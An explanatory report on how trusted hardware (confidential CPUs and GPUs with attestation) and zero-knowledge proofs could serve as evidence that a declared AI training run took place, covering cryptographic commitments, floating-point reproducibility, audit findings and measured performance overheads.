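# Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs as evidence that an AI training run took place

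## What would show that a training run took place?

A company that releases an AI model often describes the data, the method and the amount of computation it used to train the model. Outsiders mostly have to trust this description, because the finished model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it was made. Researchers in cryptography, hardware security and AI governance have been looking for evidence that could replace that trust. They call the party making a claim about a training run the *prover*, and the party who must be convinced the *verifier*. The evidence comes mainly from processors that sign a record of the software loaded on them, and from zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check a computation mathematically without seeing the private data in it.

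How strongly trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof supports a claim about a training run depends on exactly what the prover claims.

### One step, a million times over

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*, that turn text into a prediction of the next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Training starts from random weights and repeats one step. At step t, the training program holds the weights wₜ and an *optimizer state* sₜ, mostly running averages from earlier steps. It takes a batch of data Bₜ, scores the model's predictions on it with an error measure L, and computes the *gradient* gₜ, which measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. An update rule U then produces the next weights and optimizer state.

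gₜ = ∇L(wₜ, Bₜ)

(wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = U(wₜ, sₜ, gₜ)

Each training step starts from the state that the previous step produced. Anyone who has the state before a step, the batch and the update rule can recompute that step and compare the results. Developers save the state at intervals, mainly so they can restart after a crash. Each saved state is called a *checkpoint*.

Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, floating-point operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (2025) give the standard estimate for large "dense" models, in which every parameter acts on every token, as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and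 computing the gradient takes about four more. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network, so P is the number of active parameters, as in the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026).

The running example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Larger runs have followed, but Meta published a good deal about this one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 H100 GPUs (NVIDIA's data-centre processors) and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula gives about the same total, 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵. Each GPU sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, 16,384 GPUs would take about 67 days to complete the run. Meta raised the batch size from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million, which gives roughly 1.15 million steps, with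 the later ones lasting about six seconds each.

This arithmetic checks only whether Meta's numbers are consistent with each other, since Meta supplied all of them. The same paper shows that an honest run can include interruptions and changes of plan. The job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, and Meta traced six of the stops to silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Staff also changed the data mix during training and averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pre-trained weights. A verification scheme would reject Llama 3.1 if it accepted only an unbroken sequence of training steps planned in full before the run began.

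### What a prover might claim

"This model came from this run" bundles together several claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

| Claim | In the running example | One way for it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| This procedure | The stated optimizer, schedule and model design | The prover added an undeclared round of fine-tuning |
| This data | These 15.6 trillion tokens | The prover slipped in a few poisoned documents |
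| This much compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The prover reported one long run as several short ones |
| These final weights | The released file | The prover ran the declared training but released another model |
| Nothing else | No other large run on the same GPUs, or on hidden ones | The prover trained a second model between declared jobs |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the last row from the rest. Declarations must be accurate, meaning that each declared run happened as declared, and complete, meaning that no undeclared run happened. Completeness requires ruling out both undeclared work on known clusters and clusters that nobody declared. Even a flawless proof about one run doesn't rule out a second run in the next building, so a verifier who cares about completeness must account for the chips.

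Some of that accounting can be done from outside the machine. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current feeding a GPU and fitted a statistical model to permitted work only (idling and answering queries). The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. Its serious weakness was that an operator who trained during the initial recording could cause training to be classified as normal. The monitor could then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work.

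The claim about data includes a completeness claim, that no other data entered the run. Checking every step would settle this, but checking a sample might miss a handful of documents, which can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off). Establishing which data was used also doesn't establish what it contains. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish computational integrity (the output really came from this program on this input) from data integrity (the program really fetched its input from the stated source), and even data integrity does not guarantee that the source was right. Someone still has to test the training set to find out whether it contains, say, hazardous biology.

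If a prover produces a complete record of a run and every step checks out, the verifier knows that a valid record exists, but not that the prover's cluster computed it when the prover says it did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls such a record a training transcript (the data in order, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints) and describes some easy ways to fake one. The prover could present trained weights as a run's random starting point. Or it could take one long run, in which every step is real, and cut it into many short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended, so that none crosses a legal threshold. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point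 out that a prover with no independent witness could also fabricate consistent records of "phantom computations" that never took place. They propose that an auditor's device watch the traffic between machines during the run.

How much this matters depends on who is asking.

- *Customers* who pay a cloud company to train a model want to know that nobody tampered with it. A valid record ending in the delivered weights would do, whenever and wherever the machines produced it.
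- *Reviewers* of a published model are in much the same position. They want to confirm that the released data and recipe give the released weights.
- *Regulators* care about quantities. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model may count as posing systemic risk, and the running example exceeds it almost fourfold. Providers estimate the figure themselves, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. Its definition of training compute also reaches beyond the chain of steps: a provider who generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation behind all 100. A perfect proof of the chain would leave that part of the number unchecked.
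- *Treaty parties* have the hardest task. They need to know what particular machines did in a particular period, and what they did not do, and the prover may be a government with skilled hackers and some influence over the chip supply.

### Fixing a record in advance

Nearly every scheme for checking a run uses the same few cryptographic tools. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the first eight digits to ef537f25. Nobody has published a way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a prover who hands over a hash cannot swap the file later. A hash used this way is a *commitment*. If a verifier could guess the file's contents and check the guess against the hash, the prover mixes in a secret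 random string before hashing. A commitment to the running example's weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes, takes 32 bytes.

Often the verifier wants to inspect one item out of many. Take a run with four batches, A, B, C and D, and write h for the hash function. The prover hashes each batch, then hashes the results in pairs:

left = h(h(A), h(B))

right = h(h(C), h(D))

root = h(left, right)

The prover publishes only the last value, the *Merkle root*. If the verifier later asks for batch C, the prover sends C with `h(D)` and `left`. The verifier computes `h(C)`, then `right`, then the root, and compares it with the published one. Batches A, B and D stay private. In the running example of 1.15 million batches, the prover would send the batch and 21 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish one hash before training that covers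 the model design, the dataset and the initial weights.

A prover who commits to the data order before training does not yet know what weights will result, and so cannot tailor the data to produce a chosen set of weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) uses this defence against forged transcripts that other researchers had produced for small networks. But in reinforcement learning the model generates its training data as it goes, so the prover has no data to commit to at the start. A developer who adjusts the data mix midway, as Meta did, would have to commit in stages.

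The remaining tool is the *digital signature*. The holder of a private key computes a string from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that message. A signature on a false statement also passes this check, and much of the debate over trusted hardware is about who can access the key.

### Why honest recomputation gives different numbers

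Two weight files that differ in a single bit have unrelated hashes. When a verifier recomputes a training step on GPUs, the result often differs slightly from the prover's, so the hashes don't match even if the prover was honest.

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. It calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up. Real formats keep more digits but also round, so the order of additions can change the last bits of a sum. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes. The GPUs in a cluster also add up their shares of the gradient through *collective communication*, which adds another order of addition.

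*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that a given GPU routine with a given configuration and input returns the same answer every time. Results vary because the software library selects different routines depending on the chip and the shape of the data. Changing the chip also adds differences that no library setting removes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's matrix units round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Discrepancies also grow during training, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the initial parameters led to a vastly different final model.

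A verifier can respond by accepting results that are close enough. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the verifier reruns a few segments of training between checkpoints and accepts each one if the resulting weights match the recorded weights to within a set tolerance. Shavit notes that later papers found ways to fool the original procedure. A tolerance wide enough to allow for noise in honest training runs also leaves some room for cheating.

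The alternative is to remove the noise. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library that fixes the order of operations across different hardware, and Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, used it to train a whole language model. They distinguish determinism (the same machine repeats its own result) from the stricter bitwise reproducibility (different hardware gives the same bits). Their model has 1.61 billion parameters, and training it on 400 billion tokens took 28 days on 48 H100s. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on a single ordinary machine and compare hashes. By the 6PD formula, the run used about one ten-thousandth of the computation in the running example.

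It is unclear how much deterministic training would slow down larger runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, which a developer could probably accept. But Meta also split individual layers of Llama 3.1 across GPUs, which requires large data exchanges between them. For these exchanges, the existing deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss.

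### Two kinds of evidence

The hardware approach uses a *trusted execution environment*, a processor feature that isolates a program from whoever operates the machine. A *confidential GPU* extends that protection to the GPU's own memory and links. The hardware hashes the firmware and software loaded on the machine, then signs the hashes with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer to produce an *attestation report*. The report ties particular software to a particular chip, and a fresh challenge from the verifier can also show that the report is recent. The verifier infers that genuine hardware loaded the program and that the program did what its code specifies, without checking the arithmetic. This inference holds only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key or broken the isolation.

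With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the prover commits to the data and the weights, then computes a certificate that the final weights follow from the data by the stated procedure. The verifier checks the certificate without seeing the data or the weights. A false statement passes only with negligible probability, a guarantee called *soundness* that does not depend on who built or owns the machine. Producing the certificate takes far more computation than the training it covers. The certificate also does not show when or where the computation happened, since one generated two years later on rented machines would be equally valid.

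## How does a confidential GPU attest to a training job?

During training, GPUs do most of the arithmetic, while a CPU loads the data, sends the GPUs their work and saves the checkpoints. A verifier needs evidence about both kinds of processor and the connection between them. In current systems, the CPU runs the training program inside a *confidential virtual machine*, a virtual computer whose memory the *host* (the machine's operator and the operator's software) cannot access. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The virtual machine checks each GPU before sending it any work.

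### The CPU's report

The chain of evidence starts with secret keys that Intel burns into each processor at the factory. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security company CENSUS, traces how the later keys depend on these. The study examined TDX machines with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud.

When the virtual machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before handing over control. This is *measured boot*. The hashes go into registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Adding a component c to a register r replaces the register's value:

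r ← h(r, h(c))

The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Software that loads later cannot restore the value that a clean start would have given. A TDX report contains several such values, plus one field that works differently:

- *MRSEAM* is a hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that keeps virtual machines isolated.
- *MRTD* is a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, mostly its firmware.
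- *RTMR0* to *RTMR3* cover what loads afterwards, such as the operating system's kernel.
- *REPORTDATA* is 64 bytes that software inside the virtual machine can fill with anything it likes.

The processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. A separate Intel program, the *quoting enclave*, checks the report and signs its contents with an attestation key that Intel has certified. The verifier follows the certificates up to Intel's root certificate, checks that Intel has not revoked any of them, and compares each measurement in the report with its expected value.

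A valid signature does not show when the processor made the report. So the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a *nonce*, and the software in the virtual machine puts it in REPORTDATA. The processor must have made any report containing that number after the verifier chose it.

### The GPU's report

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its confidential GPUs work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls made by the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. NVIDIA's own accounts sometimes conflict. For example, the security processor that handles attestation in the patents is not the one named in a conference talk.

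NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At power-up, the GPU's security processors start in a fixed order and run only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. The GPU then derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs that key with its identity key.

The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine opens an authenticated session with the GPU, using an industry protocol called SPDM. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different channels and directions. Next comes the GPU's own attestation, which Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, also describe:

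1. A checking program in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The program collects five certificates, which link the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce and 64 records, each containing a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration.
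4. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed list of reference values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means failure.

If everything matches, the virtual machine can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, and work can begin.

### Which links the protection covers

The CPU and GPU communicate over a connection called PCIe, which the host can tap. The virtual machine therefore encrypts its data before putting it in a shared *staging buffer*. The GPU copies the data into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts it there. The data is unencrypted inside the GPU, but a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing it.

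Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte range of addresses through which a host normally controls an H100. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values. With it on, the figure fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. Public documentation does not cover what most of these locations do.

They also examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found gaps in several. On the path to the GPU's control processor, the driver encrypts the commands but leaves the queue's bookkeeping readable and writable. A hostile host might use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Reordering would matter to a verifier because it affects whether the computation ran as written, and the researchers describe it as a possible partial loss of integrity. The signals that report the end of a memory wipe are also unprotected. The timing of some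 transfers reveals their size, but this matters less to a verifier because it mainly threatens the developer's secrets.

The most important path for training carries the data, the weights and the GPU programs. It runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source computing software, and Gu and colleagues had to mark its protection as unknown. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

GPUs in the same server exchange gradients over a faster connection called NVLink. On H100 servers, multi-GPU confidential mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed. Gu and colleagues expected NVLink encryption to arrive with the next generation, Blackwell. Disks and the network between servers are outside the boundary on any generation, so software in the virtual machine has to protect whatever it stores or sends. The host can also shut down the job at any time.

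### From loaded software to finished training

If every report passes verification, the verifier knows that genuine hardware started a particular virtual machine containing a particular training program. The program might still have crashed at step 10, read a different dataset from the disk, or never started. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the presence of a program does not guarantee that anyone runs it.

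To record the training job, the measured program hashes the data and settings as it reads them, trains the model, hashes the final weights, and then requests a signed report with these hashes in REPORTDATA. Researchers call this *property attestation*. If the list of hashes exceeds the field's 64 bytes, the program can put a hash of the list there and send the list separately.

The signature proves only that a program with a certain measurement put certain bytes in the field. To learn anything about training, the verifier must read the program's source code and confirm that it requests a report only after the last step. A program could fill the field with hashes of files it never used, and the processor would still sign them.

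Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built *Laminator*, the first general system of this kind for machine learning. It used Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Its training report binds together hashes of the dataset, the model design, the training settings and the finished model. They call this report a "proof of training", but it is a signed statement, not a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier keeps a list of approved programs and the kind of report each may produce, so it rejects a training report from a program approved only for measuring accuracy. Everything ran on a CPU, and the largest of the six models, an image classifier, had 14.7 million parameters.

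Laminator can also attest to facts about a secret dataset, such as the ratio of men to women in it. The same method could run a filter for hazardous biology over a developer's training data and sign the result, without showing the data to the verifier.

### PAL\*M: a language model on a confidential GPU

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models, using a TDX virtual machine and one H100. When a dataset is too large for protected memory, the training program leaves it on the host's disk and reads records in random order as needed. If the program hashed the whole file first and read from it later, the host could change the file in between. An ordinary running hash of the records would also change with every shuffle.

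Their solution is a *multiset hash*, which gives the same result in any order. The program turns each record d and its position i into a large number, and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 2,048-bit prime q. For three records:

H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × h(d₃, 3) mod q

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so every shuffle gives the same H. But if the host swaps the first two records on the disk, the program computes h(d₂, 1) and h(d₁, 2), and H changes. The program hashes each record as it reads it, so no one can tamper with the record between the two steps.

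H does not show the order in which the model saw the data. That order depends on the shuffling code and its random seed, so the verifier has to find both in the measured software and settings. The method also assumes that the program reads each record exactly once.

A complete job runs as follows:

1. Whoever requests the job sends the operation to perform, a challenge value, and the inputs or their location. The host saves these to disk.
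2. The program in the virtual machine reads and hashes the inputs, including the model design, settings and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).
3. It trains the model on the GPU, then hashes the final weights.
4. It puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes, along with the GPU's attestation evidence, into the data for the CPU's report.
5. The quoting enclave signs the report, and anyone with the right public keys can check it later.

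Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest basing the challenge on a timestamp, since the verifier may not be present when the job starts. But a prover who starts the job could enter any date. A random number from the verifier is stronger evidence if the measured program needs it before training can begin. The run must then have taken place after the verifier sent the number and before the report arrived.

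The main test trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on a collection of unpublished novels.

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on the host's disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.014% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing those models on multiple-choice questions | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Preparing the dataset | 0.4% | 38% |

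The percentages are the share of total running time that hashing and attestation added. They exclude any time added by confidential computing itself, because the comparison runs also used a confidential virtual machine. Producing the signed evidence took about a second, and nearly all the rest of the added time was spent on hashing. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record on disk, regardless of what the program did with the record, so the percentage is large only when the program does little work per record.

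The time spent hashing would probably not prevent a large run. With records of 1,024 tokens, as in the GPT-2 test, one processor core would take about 430 days to hash the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B. If the work were split across 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, one core in each server would need about five hours during a 67-day run.

Scale is a problem for other reasons. The GPT-2 run used a single GPU and processed about 590 million tokens, so by the 6PD formula it took less than one eighty-millionth of the computation in the Llama run. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine in a cluster could report on its share of the data, since multiset hashes can be combined by multiplication. They leave to future work how to deal with corrupted machines and how to check so many reports.

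Interruptions, which were frequent in Meta's run, would also be a problem because the training report has no entry for a starting checkpoint. A long run would need a series of reports, each starting from the checkpoint hash that ended the previous one. Those hashes would have to cover the optimizer state as well as the weights.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. They confirmed that a host who controls the disk and the network cannot get the verifier to accept a forged or altered report. In the model, they assumed that the hardware works as specified and treated the GPU and the virtual machine as one trusted unit.

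### From trained weights to the model in use

A training report ends with a hash of the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) covers the testing and use of the model after training. A developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions and code, so neither sees what the other sent. The TEE runs the test and signs a report that ties the score to hashes of the weights, the code and the questions, and the report is published in a public log. When users later query the model, another TEE checks the weights against the log and loads them only if they match.

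Combined with a training report, this would let a user trace an answer back to a training run. But the prototype is far from practical for large models. Running a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on CPUs in Amazon's cloud cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU.

### When a valid report proves little

All of these systems depend on the measurement covering everything that affects the program's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) shows how easily a design can miss something. The security company examined a system that Meta had built to summarize private messages on AMD confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA confidential GPUs. The audit took place before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In several cases an attacker could have taken control while the attestation report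 remained valid:

- *Settings.* The system loaded environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) after the measurement. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load extra code. In a training job, that code could replace the function that hashes the data.
- *Hardware descriptions.* The host supplies tables that tell the operating system which devices exist, and the measurement left them out. A false table could describe a fake device with access to the virtual machine's memory.
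- *Patch level.* The client believed the version number that the firmware gave for itself, so old firmware with known holes could pass as new. AMD's certificate contains a version number that the firmware cannot fake.
- *Freshness.* Reports contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into one machine once could have gone on using its report indefinitely, from anywhere.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The fixes were better software and stricter checks on the same hardware. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults lay in the implementation rather than in the concept of a TEE, and that other developers are likely to repeat them.

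Even a complete measurement describes the machine only at launch. Schambach and colleagues point out that many cloud systems let an administrator open a command line with full control inside a running confidential virtual machine. The administrator could then read secrets or change files without changing the launch measurements. Their system measures the application as it runs, gives decryption keys only to an application that passes, and turns off the features for copying its memory. A training job could go further and leave out remote login, which the verifier could confirm from the measured image.

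A measurement is also of little use if nobody can connect it to source code. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from its published code and got the expected hash. Intel offered no way to do this for the TDX module, and Google did not publish the source code of its virtual machine firmware. A verifier could confirm that Intel and Google had approved these components, but not what the components did. The training software raises a similar difficulty because developers treat much of it as a trade secret. In a separate review of the WhatsApp system, NCC Group (2025) concluded that full transparency would require every file to be open-source and covered by attestation.

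Finally, the CPU and GPU reports might come from different machines. If the verifier collects them separately, an operator can send the CPU report from a machine without a genuine confidential GPU and the GPU report from a machine that has one. CENSUS found that Intel's service for combined reports did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so its researchers linked the reports themselves. The virtual machine created an encryption certificate and put the certificate's hash in REPORTDATA. The verifier then accepted GPU evidence only over a connection that used that certificate.

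The report from the GPU covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver that sets up the encrypted session, so the CPU's measurements have to cover the driver.

### One job on eight GPUs

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a small model on one server with eight H100s, inside a single TDX virtual machine. The training program works like the one in PAL\*M, except that it collects evidence from all eight GPUs and hashes the starting weights. The verifier sends a nonce before the job begins and receives one signed report at the end.

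| What the verifier checks | What it should match | What a match rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Intel's and NVIDIA's roots, with nothing revoked | Imitation chips and chips with revoked keys |
| MRSEAM and patch level | Intel's current values | An isolation layer with known holes |
| Debug setting | Off | A host that inspects the virtual machine through debugging tools |
| MRTD | The cloud provider's published firmware | Altered firmware |
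| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | A rebuild of the disk image from source | A different kernel, GPU driver or training program |
| Eight GPU reports | NVIDIA's reference values and eight different identity keys | Altered firmware, or one GPU reporting eight times |
| Nonce | The number the verifier sent | A report from an earlier job |
| Hashes of data and settings | The developer's earlier commitments | Substituted data, a changed recipe or fewer steps |
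| Hash of starting weights | Weights rebuilt from a public random seed | A trained model presented as a random start |
| Hash of final weights | The released file | A different model released under the same name |

The RTMR row takes the most work, because the other rows depend on what the measured program does. If the verifier cannot rebuild the image and read the code, the hashes of the data and weights are only numbers that an unknown program reported.

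Some kinds of cheating would pass every check. An attacker who had extracted a chip's attestation key could sign whatever values the verifier expected. The developer could run a second, undeclared virtual machine, which would not appear in the declared machine's report. Because H100s don't encrypt NVLink traffic, someone with access to the links could alter the gradients as they pass between GPUs. The training program would then hash the corrupted weights correctly, and the verifier would accept them.

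## How much does confidential computing slow training, and at what scale?

On one server with eight GPUs, confidential mode makes each step of full training take about 11% to 27% longer. No public measurements cover more than one server, although frontier runs use thousands.

### Where the time goes

A GPU does arithmetic at nearly the same speed with confidential computing on or off, because the data inside the chip is unencrypted. The delays come from moving data and commands between chips.

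Data passing between the CPU and a GPU has to go through the encrypted staging buffer. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that the fastest kind of transfer to a B300 GPU dropped from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11 with confidential computing on. The CPU has to encrypt everything first, and in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that only about one processor core per GPU can do this at a time. Using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed from 10.2 gigabytes per second to 5.4.

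This link matters little for training on text. A 16-million-token batch from the Llama 3.1 run is 64 megabytes at four bytes per token. Sending it at 10 gigabytes per second would take less than 7 milliseconds of a six-second step.

The CPU also sends the GPU commands, each of which starts a routine. In confidential mode, these commands travel over an encrypted channel. On a single GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 in ordinary mode. With eight GPUs in confidential mode, they measured about 31 microseconds per command.

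This delay adds up when each command starts only a little arithmetic. In a synthetic test that imitated a model answering queries, the CPU sent 181 commands per step, and confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence in advance and started it with one command, the ratio fell to 1.04.

Traffic between GPUs matters most for large training jobs. Blackwell GPUs (B200 and B300) encrypt their NVLink connections, unlike the older Hopper generation (H100 and H200). Asad and Grunseid tested the *all-reduce*, the operation that sums gradients across GPUs, on four B200s. With confidential computing on, its bandwidth fell from 185 gigabytes per second to 156, a drop of about 16%, although their paper lists it as 10%. Small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

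Encryption does not explain all of the slowdown. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink traffic. They attribute the delay to setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware, so faster encryption would not remove it.

Blackwell's confidential mode also prevents the switches that connect the GPUs from adding up gradients in transit, as they normally can. Unlike in Hopper's confidential mode, the switches are untrusted and handle only encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the adding.

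### The 41-fold slowdown

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published slowdowns. It covers data-parallel training, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model, works on different examples, and combines its gradients with those of the other GPUs. On four GPUs, confidential computing made a training step 8.68 times as long on average across six models. For GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the step was 41.6 times as long.

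These figures come from encryption routines that Lee and colleagues wrote and ran on the GPUs themselves, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for training on several confidential GPUs in one virtual machine. When they compared the routines with an H100 in confidential mode, the running times for language models differed by 1.3% on average. But the comparison used only one GPU, so it could not test traffic between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

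The experiment does show how quickly encrypted messages multiply. In the usual form of all-reduce, n GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around a ring. They need n − 1 exchanges to add up the pieces and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. In each exchange, a GPU encrypts one outgoing piece and decrypts one incoming piece. If a training step contains k all-reduces, the number of cryptographic operations per GPU is:

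4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, which gives 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Memory limits also restricted each GPU to one training example at a time, so it did little arithmetic to offset the delays.

Training software normally sends gradients in many small batches, so that the GPUs can communicate and calculate at the same time. Lee and colleagues raised the size of these batches from 44 megabytes to 430, which cut the number of transfers per step to nine. Each transfer then took 1.6 times as long to encrypt and check, but the total encryption overhead fell by 90%.

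The paper reports that GPT-2-XL training was still 3.03 times slower than without protection. This is hard to reconcile with the 7.31-fold speed-up it also reports from the larger batches, which would leave training about 5.7 times slower.

With the original settings, the emulated slowdown on eight GPUs averaged 16-fold. Tests on real eight-GPU servers have found nothing close to this.

### Measurements on eight real GPUs

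Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They ran each job on the same server, with eight B200 GPUs and the same disks, once in confidential mode and once in ordinary mode. They restarted the machine between runs because leftover state on a GPU can distort the timing. In one early run without a restart, a job appeared to slow by 16% when the true slowdown was 2%.

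The main training test used a dense model with 41 billion parameters. Each step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode, 13% longer than the 13.95 seconds it took in ordinary mode.

Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in confidential mode for its customers. They measured fine-tuning of published models, using one run per mode and typically timing 80 to 100 steps. They report lost throughput, which the table converts to step times, as it does for all the results. A 21% loss in throughput means each step takes 27% longer.

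| Job on eight GPUs | GPU | Step time relative to ordinary mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense model, 16-bit arithmetic | B200 | 1.13 | Asad and Grunseid |
| 41B dense model, 8-bit arithmetic | B200 | 1.24 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43B | B200 | 1.11 | Asad and Grunseid |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | B300 | 1.27 | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 1.42 | Verma and Drean |
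| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | H200 | 1.22 | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 1.48 | Verma and Drean |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. Each step takes less arithmetic than in full fine-tuning but involves many of the same commands and transfers, so the delays take up a larger share of the time.

The two studies used different models and software, so it is hard to say why full fine-tuning on B300s slowed down about twice as much as the dense 16-bit model on B200s. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns.

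The 8-bit result is weak evidence about a well-tuned run, because 8-bit numbers should make training faster, but here they lengthened the step from 13.95 seconds to 14.5 even in ordinary mode.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, but the drop in bandwidth they measured doesn't seem large enough to explain it. An all-reduce takes about 19% longer at 156 gigabytes per second than at 185. The GPUs would have had to spend about 70% of the step doing nothing but communicating for that to make the whole step 13% longer. The fixed delays and no longer being able to do additions in the switches probably contributed too.

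In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA claims a much better figure, 98% of unprotected performance, but for inference, the use of a finished model. Asad and Grunseid also measured losses of only 1% to 3% for well-configured inference, but 30% to 40% on the same hardware with standard software.

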